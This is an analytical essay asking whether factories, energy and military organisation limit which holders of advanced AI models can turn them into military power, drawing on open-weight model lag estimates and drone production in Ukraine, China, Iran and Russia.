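# Do factories, energy and military organisation limit which AI holders gain military power?

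## From an AI model to a fighting force

Military power depends on weapons, on the factories and electricity needed to produce them, and on people trained to use them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help design weapons, guide them and plan their use. An AI holder is any state or group able to run a highly capable AI model, whether it built, bought, downloaded or stole the model. The industrial filter is the claim that production and energy requirements stop most AI holders from becoming military powers. If the claim is right, decisive military power stays with the United States, China and perhaps a few others, however widely the models spread.

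The claim rests on a trained model being much easier to copy than a motor plant, a power station or a trained drone unit. A model consists of its weights, which are a very large file of numbers. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An ordinary one-gigabit connection moves that much data in about three and a half hours.

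### How far the models have spread

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the best of these open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

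The lag is longer for hacking, the skill with the most direct military use. Barry put it at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the British AI Security Institute had estimated four months for narrow tasks and seven for simulated attacks on whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. All of these estimates compare released models. Companies may reach a given score in private well before they sell access to the model, so the true lead of the best-placed holder is probably somewhat longer.

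Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and more for heavy use. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, concluded that most people who have the model file cannot run it, Tom's Hardware reported. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. By its figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. A government can buy a few servers fairly easily unless export controls prevent it. The hardware is a more serious obstacle for an armed group, so industrial capacity limits who can use a model, to a small extent, even before any weapon is involved.

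Still, a lag of three to seven months is short by industrial standards. If military power depended only on AI models, dozens of states would be less than a year behind the leaders.

### The conversion chain

The conversion chain is the series of steps from a model to usable force: design, testing, parts, assembly, energy, training and command. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, described most of it in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Battlefield observations prompt ideas, laboratories establish the science, engineers design and build prototypes, test ranges check them, factories scale up production and units receive the result. Skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step. Lavelle argues that very capable AI would make thought abundant, and that laboratories, test ranges and production lines would then become the scarce inputs.

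A small autonomous strike drone illustrates the steps from an AI model to a fighting force. One example is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot normally flies through its camera and uses once, fitted with software that can finish the attack if the radio link fails.

The AI holder gains most in *design*. A model that needs eight data-centre processors cannot run on a drone, but it can help engineers write the much smaller program that does, and redesign the airframe around that program. *Testing* slows the work because a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. Somebody has to fly the drone in wind, in smoke and against jamming, and those flights cannot be rushed.

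Drone *motors* need permanent magnets, and China dominates magnet production, according to a study of drone supply chains by RUSI (2025), the London defence institute. *Batteries* need refined lithium and graphite. China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 per cent of the graphite material for battery anodes, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. By contrast, a handful of Western plants produce the specialised *chips* for radio amplifiers and infrared sensors, and those plants need years to expand. A cheap FPV drone can do without the most specialised chips, but it still needs a flight controller, a camera and a processor for its guidance software.

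The *explosive* comes from a separate industry, with its own chemical plants and safety rules. *Assembly* is the easiest physical step to set up. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes how technicians attached to Ukrainian combat units join the transmission modules, flight controllers and sensors in small workshops, then test the drone before anyone adds the charge. A country can therefore assemble drones without being able to make all their parts. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence outlet, puts Ukraine's domestic share at 85 per cent for frames and housings, 50 to 70 per cent for communication and control equipment, and at most 25 per cent for motors and flight electronics. These figures are approximate because they come from interviews with manufacturers and open market data, but it is plausible that the share falls as parts become harder to make. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian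 research group, describes the resulting industry as resilient but not independent.

Several steps in the chain depend on electricity. Magnet and battery plants use it, as do the data centres that run the model, and crews near the front need it to charge their batteries.

A drone also needs *operators* who know when its guidance software works and when it fails. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats buying military AI and building troops' trust and skill as separate challenges, and money solves the first more readily. *Command* covers choosing targets, allocating drones between units and reporting results to the engineers. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that had poor range and altitude performance until pilots' reports led engineers to fit the Merlin engine. He proposes that satellites carry such reports to data centres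 within seconds, but Daniels advises the American military to assume that it will mostly operate where connections are poor or absent. If Daniels is right, the feedback AI designers depend on will often be slow or incomplete where they most need it.

### Two ways to combine the links

Whether a strong link can make up for a weak one is a question about arithmetic as much as about war. Suppose that force depends on four inputs: AI, production, energy and integration, where integration means trained operators, organisation and command. In the weakest-link model, the smallest input sets the total:

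force = min(AI, production, energy, integration)

In the multiplying model, force is the product of all four:

force = AI × production × energy × integration

Invented scores for three imaginary countries show how much depends on the choice. Each score stands for the size of force that one input could support if the others were plentiful.

| Country | AI | Production | Energy | Integration | Weakest link | Product |
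|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software state | 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1,920 |
| Balanced state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 625 |
| Factory state | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1,600 |

The two models rank the countries in opposite orders. Under the weakest-link model, the balanced state comes first and the software state last, because the software state can build only three factories' worth of drones, however good its designs are. Under the multiplying model, the software state leads and the balanced state falls far behind.

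The models also imply different next steps for the software state. Under the multiplying model, doubling its AI score to 20 or its production score to 6 would raise its product to the same 3,840. Under the weakest-link model, doubling the AI score would leave its result at 3, while doubling the production score would raise it to 6, the highest of the three. Industry is therefore a strict filter only under something close to the weakest-link model. Under the multiplying model it is a soft filter, because better AI can offset a shortage of factories. In both models, a zero anywhere in the chain gives zero force, so AI cannot replace industry altogether.

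Real drones follow a mixture of the two. A quadcopter needs four motors, a battery, a flight controller and a charge, and software cannot replace any of them, so the scarcest input limits the number of finished drones. The number of hits, however, is the number of drones launched multiplied by the share that hit. At a hit rate of 60 per cent, 10,000 drones achieve as many hits as 30,000 drones at 20 per cent, so the better software replaces 20,000 drones. But a hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if it starts at 20 per cent, better guidance can multiply hits by five at most. Any further gain from AI would have to come from something else, such as a cheaper design, a better choice of targets or faster production.

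### Denial, punishment and defeat

How many countries can turn an AI model into military power also depends on what they want to do with that power. Three examples, from easiest to hardest, are denial, which means stopping an attacker; punishment, which means hurting a rival repeatedly at a distance; and defeat, which means breaking a major power's armed forces.

A country can achieve denial on its own territory with short-range weapons and short supply lines. Punishment requires a steady supply of weapons that can fly hundreds of kilometres and a way to find targets far from the front. Defeat requires enough of everything to outlast or overwhelm an opponent that is also producing, adapting and fighting back.

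In the invented example, suppose that denial requires a weakest-link score of at least 3, punishment 4 and defeat 5. All three countries can then deny, two can punish and one can defeat. A statement such as "only a few states can turn AI into military power" may therefore be true of defeat but false of denial, and two people who quote different numbers of capable countries may agree on the facts. With suitable thresholds, the multiplying model gives the same counts, but the country capable of defeat is the software state instead of the balanced state.

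*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first developer of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The paper defines this as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world unilaterally, both militarily and economically. At the extreme, the holder could disarm any opponent quickly and with little loss to itself. The means that the paper collects from this school vary in how much manufacturing they need, from massive drone swarms, which need factories on a huge scale, to advanced cyberattacks, which need hardly any.

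In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that American or Chinese success with artificial general intelligence (AGI) "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI, or AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. He argues that the state would still have to apply its AGI to specific valuable tasks at lower cost than the alternatives, and that in some cases this could prove unworkable. He thinks new military capabilities are one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects.

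Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if its applications are integrated into military capabilities. These arguments rest on history and on how states work, and Stokes calls his own method informed speculation. They give good reason to think that turning AI into military power would still take several steps after AGI, but they do not settle which step would be the main constraint. The two countries Stokes examines are also the ones that industrial limits would constrain least. He advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which fits the idea that the software would be easier to take than the industry around it.

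### Five views of the narrowest link

People who accept that such a chain exists disagree about which step limits military power most, and whether AI could ease that limit. The first view is that factories are the main limit, so whoever can manufacture at scale gains the power. The second is that cheap weapons and traded parts let many countries gain it. Ukraine's rise from about 3,000 drones in early 2022 to 4 million FPV drones (ChinaTalk, *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*) suggests as much. The third is that the main limit is the armed forces' ability to absorb AI, a problem that *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) divides into eight bottlenecks. The fourth is that advanced AI will build the industry its holder lacks, so production is no longer a separate input and rises with the AI score. The fifth is that cyberattack and new weapon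 designs can replace mass production, so an AI holder could do serious military harm with very few factories.

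## First view: whoever can manufacture at scale gains the power

Lavelle (2025), in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon*, expects AI to make engineering talent abundant. If it does, that talent will no longer separate strong militaries from weak ones. The advantage would pass to whoever owns the laboratories, test ranges and production lines, which would remain scarce because they can't be copied like software. He also warns the United States against relying on a lead in AI models. His example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 despite American export controls on advanced chips.

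### The steps that AI speeds up

In Lavelle's development cycle, AGI would greatly speed up generating ideas and engineering design, because a model can do both on a computer. The other steps need equipment, materials or people in the field. A model may propose a new material for an engine, but a laboratory still has to make the material and measure its properties. Engineers then need wind tunnels, high-temperature chambers and test ranges to find out whether a prototype works.

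Manufacturing is hard to speed up because somebody has to rearrange the assembly line, find the raw materials and hire skilled workers. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Lavelle uses Moravec's paradox to explain the difficulty. The paradox is that reasoning is often easier for computers than physical tasks that people do without thinking. He wrote in January 2025 that general-purpose robots were still clumsy at many of the tasks involved in building military hardware.

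An invented example shows how much the slow steps matter. Suppose a new drone takes 24 months to develop and produce, with 10 months of thinking and 14 of laboratory work, testing and manufacturing. Country A has AI that makes the thinking ten times faster, so it needs 1 + 14 = 15 months. Country B has weaker AI that only doubles the speed of thinking, but enough laboratories, test ranges and factories to halve the time the physical work takes, so it needs 5 + 7 = 12 months. Even if Country A's AI could think instantly, Country A would still finish later, because the physical work alone would take it 14 months.

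The example assumes that AI does not change the physical work. In practice, better simulation might reduce the number of test flights, and a simpler design might be quicker to build, so Country A's disadvantage would probably be smaller.

Lavelle advises the Pentagon to build physical capacity before the software is ready. He wants it to place steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons, so that manufacturers stay busy and get used to design changes. A country that already has thousands of drones can improve many of them with a software update, but a country without drones needs factories to build them first.

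Some writers think that arguments of this kind underestimate AI. Small Wars Journal notes that analysts raised the same bottleneck objection to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, and claims that the timelines in both have so far proved remarkably accurate. But that record mostly concerns what models can do, and models can improve quickly even if factories do not. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) expects that a total war with a rival such as China would remove most of the barriers to American military AI, but thinks some technical and industrial problems would remain because they take time to solve even with plenty of money.

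### Industrial power before AI

The idea that only a few places can produce great military strength is much older than AI. In 1948 George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, argued that only five centres of industrial and military power mattered to American security. Dickinson College's *containment doctrine* lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Moscow held one of the five and part of another, so American security depended on keeping the rest out of Soviet control. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Kennan therefore stressed rebuilding Western Europe, western Germany and Japan.

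Kennan's list of industrial powers left out China. In November 1948 his planning staff judged that the growing power of the Chinese Communists was unlikely to be catastrophic for American interests. China now has the largest manufacturing sector in the world. A list that is a good guide to the next war can therefore be a poor guide to one two generations later.

Political scientists later turned the same idea into a number. The Composite Index of National Capability covers six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each measure, the index takes the state's share of the world total. The score is the mean of the six shares:

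index = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Suppose a state has 20 per cent of the world's population, 20 per cent of its urban population, 50 per cent of its steel production, 25 per cent of its energy consumption, 10 per cent of its soldiers and 13 per cent of its military spending. The index averages these six shares, so the state scores 23 per cent. Each measure has the same weight, so ten extra points of steel production raise the score as much as ten extra points of military spending. The index has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s. It has no measure of electronics or software, so it is only a rough guide to who could build drones.

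Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, objected in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that indexes of this kind count gross resources, when a state can only fight with its net resources. These are what it has left for a foreign war after feeding its people, keeping order at home and paying for production. Imagine two countries, each with an economy of $5 trillion. One has a billion people who produce $5,000 each, and the other has 100 million who produce $50,000 each. The larger country has ten times as many people to support. Beckley's measure multiplies total output by output per person, so the smaller country scores ten times as high.

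By that measure the United States was still well ahead of China when he wrote. His objection is serious for warships and combat aircraft, which need skilled workers and materials that a poor country cannot easily spare. It matters less for cheap drones if a country can make huge numbers of them with a small part of its industry.

### The prediction that drones would not spread

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, applied the industrial argument to drones and questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily between countries. They described two obstacles. The platform challenge is making an advanced weapon, which takes laboratories, test and production facilities, and experience that firms cannot easily bring from other fields. The adoption challenge is using the weapon, which takes suitable organisation and infrastructure.

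Gilli and Gilli tested this theory on three types of drone: loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it; surveillance drones; and unmanned combat aircraft, which carry weapons and can fly largely autonomously. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such drones, so they concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

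Their article for The Diplomat gives several cases. From the late 1990s, France funded several programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones. All failed, and in 2013 France decided to buy the American Reaper, a large drone that can carry missiles. Turkey had not managed to build an equivalent of the Predator, the Reaper's simpler predecessor. Iraq had armed drones, but its first strike with them killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters.

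More than 80 countries already had drones by then, but the two authors thought this number meant little, like a count of a country's trains that ignores its railways. Most countries had no communications satellites or advanced command centres, so they could not fly drones much more than 100 kilometres away. Existing drones were also easy to shoot down or jam. The authors predicted that only the richest and most advanced countries would field drones good enough to affect the global distribution of military power.

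The prediction has held up fairly well for large, expensive drones in defended airspace. In *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, a post on his personal blog, Vernon describes the Predator and Reaper family as obsolete outside the most permissive airspace. He says the same of the TB-2, a Turkish armed drone that people considered cheap before the war in Ukraine. But the TB-2 also counts against Gilli and Gilli, because Turkey learned to build its own armed drone. So did Iran, which Gilli and Gilli had dismissed as a country with a long history of producing fake weapons. Iran went on to make the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, which is a longer-range drone that flies into its target.

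The prediction was least accurate for cheap drones. Gilli and Gilli thought that drones with limited range and sensors were not very relevant to international stability, and that armed groups would do better with mortars and car bombs. Ukraine is not a rich country, but according to a guest on ChinaTalk, its industry can now make up to 5 million FPV drones a year. Asia Times cites an estimate by the analyst Jorge Rivero that drone strikes cause 70 per cent of Russian casualties. The host of an interview from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that drones were making "perhaps a decisive difference" in Sudan's civil war.

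A small drone can be easy to shoot down and still be worth using if it costs a few hundred dollars. Gilli and Gilli judged drones mainly by quality and did not expect quantity to make up for so much. But Ukraine has used its drones mainly for denial and has not broken Russia's armed forces. Their forecast therefore looks wrong about denial, though it may still be right about defeating an opponent's forces.

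A capable AI model could also weaken one of the two obstacles by supplying some of the engineering knowledge that France lacked in the 2000s, but it could not supply the test facilities or production lines.

### China's lead in manufacturing

If quantity matters this much, China is in the strongest position. It accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing by value, compared with about a sixth for the United States. Its lead is much larger in small drones. According to the Hoover Institution, the Chinese company DJI has 76 per cent of the global commercial market for them, and American and European producers cannot make even a few thousand high-capability drones. China exported $3.1 billion worth of drones in 2025 and Taiwan $93 million, according to the Stimson Center.

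China is also connecting its drone industry to its car industry. ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026) describes Liangping, a district of Chongqing where officials are applying car assembly methods to drones and using the city's car and motorcycle suppliers to cut costs. The district also has 8,000 square kilometres of airspace for drone tests, one of the inputs Lavelle expects to become scarce. The claims about cost and speed come from officials promoting their own district, so the actual savings may be smaller.

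Shipbuilding shows why civilian capacity is an uncertain guide to military output. American Affairs cites a US Office of Naval Intelligence estimate that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Yet China is building warships at only 3.3 times the American rate. The gap is partly a choice, since China could order more warships. But merchant shipyards do not necessarily have the weapons, sensors and specialised workers that warships need, and drone factories may have a similar problem.

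### How many drones China could make in a war

In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) claim that China's civilian manufacturers could retool in less than a year and then make one billion armed drones annually, without slowing the rest of the economy. That is 200 times the capacity of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drone industry. They calculate that China would need less than 1 per cent of its assembly capacity, less than 5 per cent of its battery output and a fraction of its circuit-board capacity.

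Feldmann and Keselman explain the assembly figure by comparing drones with American cars. A simple FPV drone has about ten parts, while a car has about 30,000. The United States makes roughly 10 million cars a year, so its car industry assembles about 300 billion parts a year. A billion drones would have 10 billion parts. They call this approximately 1 per cent of the car industry's capacity, although their own numbers give about 3 per cent, which is still small.

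Batteries are more of a problem for the estimate. A billion drones would need about 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries a year, or 250 watt-hours each. This is less than 5 per cent of China's output, as the two authors claim, only if China makes more than 5 terawatt-hours a year, over six times the capacity they expected the United States to have in 2026. They give no Chinese total. They also leave out explosives. If each drone carried one kilogram, a billion drones would need a million tonnes.

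Feldmann is a manufacturing entrepreneur, and both authors want Congress to approve $25–30 billion of drone purchases over five years, so they have a reason to emphasise China's potential.

TecnoAndroid's *Droni militari, la Cina rischia di non reggere la produzione* reports a much less impressive result from a simulation by the Beijing Institute of Technology. If military demand tripled, China's drone industry could fill only about 63 per cent of the orders, even if China used up its stocks, added shifts, opened new lines and converted civilian factories. If the industry could just meet demand before the increase, it would deliver 3 × 0.63 = 1.9 times as many drones as before. To reach a billion a year with that increase, China would already have to make about 530 million military drones a year.

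The two results differ so much partly because they concern different products. Feldmann and Keselman imagine one simple design with about ten parts, which any competent factory could assemble. The simulation covers many types of military drone, with different sensors, communication systems and specialised components. A new assembly line does not help if the factory cannot get one of those components.

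Military standards also slow the conversion of civilian factories. Asia Times reports that a 2025 study by John Van Oudenaren for the China Aerospace Studies Institute found that China's armed forces rely heavily on civilian companies such as DJI. According to the study, these companies lack military-grade standards and the secure supply chains that a war would require. Ukraine's experience suggests that an army can lower its standards for single-use drones, so the standards are probably a bigger obstacle for surveillance aircraft than for FPV drones.

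Feldmann and Keselman also argue that better defences could not make up for a lack of factories. Shooting down a $500 drone with a million-dollar missile is too expensive. Lasers are cheaper to fire, but the authors calculate that stopping a million drones along a 10-kilometre front in an hour would take about 278 powerful lasers, each destroying one drone per second. Together the lasers would draw about 800 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They conclude that the only affordable defence against a cheap swarm is another cheap swarm, which also has to be made in a factory.

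Very few countries could match China even if the estimate of a billion drones a year is 100 times too high. China could then still make 10 million a year, twice what Ukraine's FPV industry can make after years of war.

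## Second view: cheap weapons and traded parts let many countries in

A country can gain useful military power without matching China's factories. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, thinks weak states and even armed groups can now carry out accurate strikes that only the richest militaries could once afford. He calls this change "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap weapons that are accurate enough to do work that once required expensive ones.

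In the Second World War, air forces used large numbers of imprecise weapons, and fewer than one bomb in five fell within 1,000 feet of its target. Late in the Cold War, the United States chose precise weapons and accepted having fewer of them. Horowitz argues that militaries no longer have to choose between numbers and precision.

### Why accurate strikes used to be rare

Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, give three reasons why few countries could copy American precision strike. A country needed several technologies at once: something to find the target, an aircraft or ship to carry the weapon, and a weapon accurate enough to hit. Most of these were very expensive. Its armed forces also needed highly trained people and a doctrine that made the pieces work together.

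The two authors scored countries on eight technologies, including satellites, submarines and cruise missiles, and found that the United States had held a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. But the scores measure qualities such as range, payload and speed, not quantity, so a million small drones would add little to a country's score.

Cheap drones weaken the first two obstacles. A one-way attack drone is both the carrier and the weapon, and a second drone or a commercial satellite can find the target. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) lists the main inputs as commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and autonomy, and easy access to precision guidance. A country can get all of these from abroad, so in this view it can import much of the production capacity it lacks. Cheap parts help much less with the third obstacle, because a country cannot buy trained troops the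 way it buys parts.

The low price also means that an attacker can lose most of its drones and still hit targets cheaply. Horowitz and Kahn put the cost of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000 and say that defenders in Ukraine can often shoot down up to 80 per cent of an attack. Suppose an attacker launches 100 Shaheds at $35,000 each and 20 get through. The attack costs $3.5 million, or $175,000 for each drone that arrives. An American air-launched cruise missile can cost $2 million, so it would be more expensive per hit even if every missile got through, although it carries a much larger warhead.

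As with FPV drones, the defender pays more than the attacker. Stopping the other 80 drones with the Coyote, a fairly cheap American interceptor, would cost $10 million at one shot per drone. Using Patriot missiles instead, at about $4 million each, would cost $320 million.

This advantage may shrink as defenders find cheaper weapons. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security, and in February these drones accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region. If cheap interceptors work equally well elsewhere, precise mass will make denial easier and punishment harder.

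### Why assembly needs so little industry

Building a small drone requires a workbench, simple tools and a supply of parts, whereas building a tank requires a factory that can cut and weld thick armour, machine large gun barrels and move vehicles weighing tens of tonnes. A combat aircraft needs a jet engine that only a few countries can make.

AviationPros describes a plant near Salt Lake City where a company called Vector makes a few hundred military quadcopters a month and is preparing to make thousands. For American companies like this, finding motors, batteries and cameras that meet American rules against Chinese components can be harder than assembly.

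Ukrainian makers similarly produce most of their own frames but few of their motors. The Snake Island Institute explains that motors, electronics and optics require advanced equipment, experienced engineers and a large investment before the first sale. A country that buys these parts needs none of this, so a lack of industry stops it from making weapons only if the sellers refuse to sell.

### How Ukraine went from imports to millions of drones

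Ukraine is the best example for this view because its drone industry started from almost nothing. Catarina Buchatskiy, the Snake Island Institute's director of analytics, gave a figure of about 3,000 drones for early 2022 on ChinaTalk, though it probably covers the whole year. The institute's *Building the Arsenal* estimates that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and imported 530,000, nearly all of them from China. By that estimate, Ukraine made less than 1 per cent of its new drones.

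Many of the imports were DJI quadcopters, which volunteers bought on the civilian market and took to the front. In April 2022 DJI stopped selling directly to both Ukraine and Russia, so Ukrainian units had to buy them on grey markets. In 2023 parliament removed value added tax and customs duties on imported drones and finished components. For most of that year, cities could also pass local income tax to the brigades registered there, and the brigades spent it on drones. The number of Ukrainian drone makers rose from 7 in 2022 to 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024.

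The government also began buying weapons much faster. Before 2022, a new weapon could take up to ten years to go from a written requirement to delivery, said Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank. The fastest purchases now take about ten days, and a missile can take a year and a half, Voice of America reported.

Estimates of drone output in 2023 range from 300,000 (Bondar) to 800,000 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). The later figures are more consistent, at about 2.2 million in 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, and about 4 million in 2025. Buchatskiy described the 4 million as FPV drones alone, but Just Security counts only about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, so 4 million is more likely the total for all types.

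Buchatskiy also says that Ukraine now does the final assembly of 99 per cent of its drones. The Defence Ministry puts the figure at 95 per cent for the drones it buys, according to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026). Neither figure accounts for where the parts were made. Ukraine's imports of drone components rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024, so the country replaced many imported drones with imported parts.

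The design of Ukrainian drones makes this easier. Revels and Uribe, writing for the Modern War Institute, call the designs "Lego-style" because makers build them from interchangeable modules. If Russian jamming blocks one type of radio, a workshop can fit another and keep the rest of the drone. Army units' workshops replace video transmitters, try different flight controllers and adapt to Russian jamming every week. Standard modules also let these workshops repair a damaged drone near the front without sending it back to the factory.

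More than 160 companies in Ukraine make FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn argue in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (2026) that scattering production across workshops protects the industry, because there is no single advanced plant for Russia to destroy. Russian strikes have not meaningfully reduced Ukraine's output. Russia also reached mass production, but through central control and a few standard models, so a country does not need hundreds of small makers to produce drones in large numbers.

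### What the 2026 figures count

Estimates of Ukrainian drone production in 2026 range from 5 million to 10 million. President Volodymyr Zelensky gave the highest figure at the G7 summit in June, as bigmir)net's *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026) reported. Much of the difference comes from what each person counted.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 million | Buchatskiy, on ChinaTalk | FPV drones that Ukraine could make in a year |
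| More than 8 million | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, January | FPV drones that Ukraine could make in a year |
| 5–6 million | Horowitz and colleagues, June | Expected output of all unmanned systems |
| 7–8 million | Bondar, in Voice of America, 30 November | Expected output of all drones |
| About 10 million | Zelensky, in bigmir)net, June | Planned output of all drones |

The first two figures both describe capacity, meaning what the factories could make if somebody ordered and paid for it, but they differ, perhaps because Buchatskiy was repeating an older estimate. If the council is right, Ukraine had capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones in January 2026 but had made only about 3 million in the previous year, so more than half of that capacity was idle.

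The main shortage was money. In October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Ukraine could make up to 10 million drones in 2026 if its partners provided the funding, according to UNN's *Ukraine needs more drones to hold the front line*. He was asking them for $4 billion, which would buy 10 million FPV drones at $400 each or 1,000 Patriot missiles.

Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year therefore began as an estimate of what Ukraine could make with enough foreign money. By June 2026 he called it the plan for the year, and on 15 July he said Ukraine was already making drones at that rate, Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* reported. In April his Defence Ministry had planned for just over 7 million, according to Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026).

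Bondar's 7–8 million is probably the best estimate, because she gave it with only a month of the year left and it counts expected output. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8–9 million for FPV drones alone in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). If he is right, the total for all types could exceed Zelensky's 10 million, but he does not explain how he reached that figure.

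The ministry's purchases are a poor guide to production. Despite its title, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is about orders and deliveries. Deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency had risen almost 3.7 times from the same period of 2025. If total output had grown as fast, Ukraine would be making nearly 15 million drones a year, more than even Zelensky claims. So the agency was probably buying a larger share of the country's drones than before.

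Horowitz's argument does not depend on which of these estimates is right. Ukraine, whose economy ranks about 57th in the world according to Horowitz and Schwartz, raised its drone output roughly a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

Other countries might find this harder to repeat. Ukraine had a large software industry whose workers moved into defence, foreign partners who paid for weapons, and an invasion that made the work urgent. A country at peace could buy the same parts but would probably build up much more slowly.

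### How the Shahed spread

The Shahed-136 can fly up to 2,000 kilometres, so it is a better test than the FPV drone of whether a middling power can also punish a distant rival. Iran developed it under international sanctions, and as late as 2019 the American Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran lacked a modern air force.

Russia began by importing 200 to 600 of these drones a month from Iran. It then set up a factory in the Alabuga economic zone that produces the airframes and major components itself and can make more than 5,000 drones a month, according to Revels and Uribe. The Snake Island Institute found that Chinese companies still sent $14.5 million worth of parts and materials to the zone's Shahed makers in 2023 and 2024, despite sanctions on them. In 2026 Russia advertised a target of up to 1,000 drones a day, or about 30,000 a month. The target may be partly propaganda, but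 the existing factory already produces far more than Iran originally supplied.

The United States copied the Shahed too, and used its version, LUCAS, against Iran in 2026. The drone spread from a heavily sanctioned country to two of the world's strongest militaries, which supports Horowitz's claim that useful weapons no longer require the most advanced industry. It also suggests that a small country cannot keep its advantage for long, because a larger industry can easily copy a simple design. Horowitz and Kahn accept this, and say precise mass could also help the most powerful countries if they invest in it.

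Iran did considerable damage with these drones in the 2026 war. By 2 March, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 689 Iranian drones aimed at its territory. Defenders across the region shot down most of the drones, but one attack killed six American service members, and other strikes destroyed American radar systems. The attacks also used up interceptors that take years to replace, because Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot missiles in 2025. But the attacks did not stop the United States and Israel from bombing Iran and destroying its missile launchers.

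### What armed groups have done with drones

Among armed groups, the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have gone furthest with cheap weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz report that the Houthis attack ships in the Red Sea with Iranian Shahed drones, their own versions of them, cheaper drones and uncrewed boats. The attacks have cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) report in *One‑way attack drones* that other groups aligned with Iran have used FPV drones against American forces in the Middle East.

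The Houthis had several advantages that another group might lack. Iran supplied the technology, and merchant ships are slow, unarmoured targets that have to pass close to the Yemeni coast. The Houthis could make this trade route dangerous, but they could not stop American warships from firing missiles at them in Yemen.

In Myanmar, groups resisting the 2021 coup adapted commercial drones to bomb army positions and used them to help capture many towns. The army later acquired more drones and retook some of the towns. A cheap weapon can give a weak force a temporary advantage, but a richer opponent can usually buy more of it.

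Most of these attacks did not need an advanced AI model. Armed groups had already gained accurate weapons through trade, outside help and simple guidance systems.

### How the first view replies

Supporters of the first view can accept nearly all of this and still think factories decide major wars. Ukraine has achieved denial and some punishment but has not defeated Russia's armed forces. It retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 and made further small gains in the spring, mostly thanks to drones, but Horowitz and colleagues say these successes may not make a settlement more likely.

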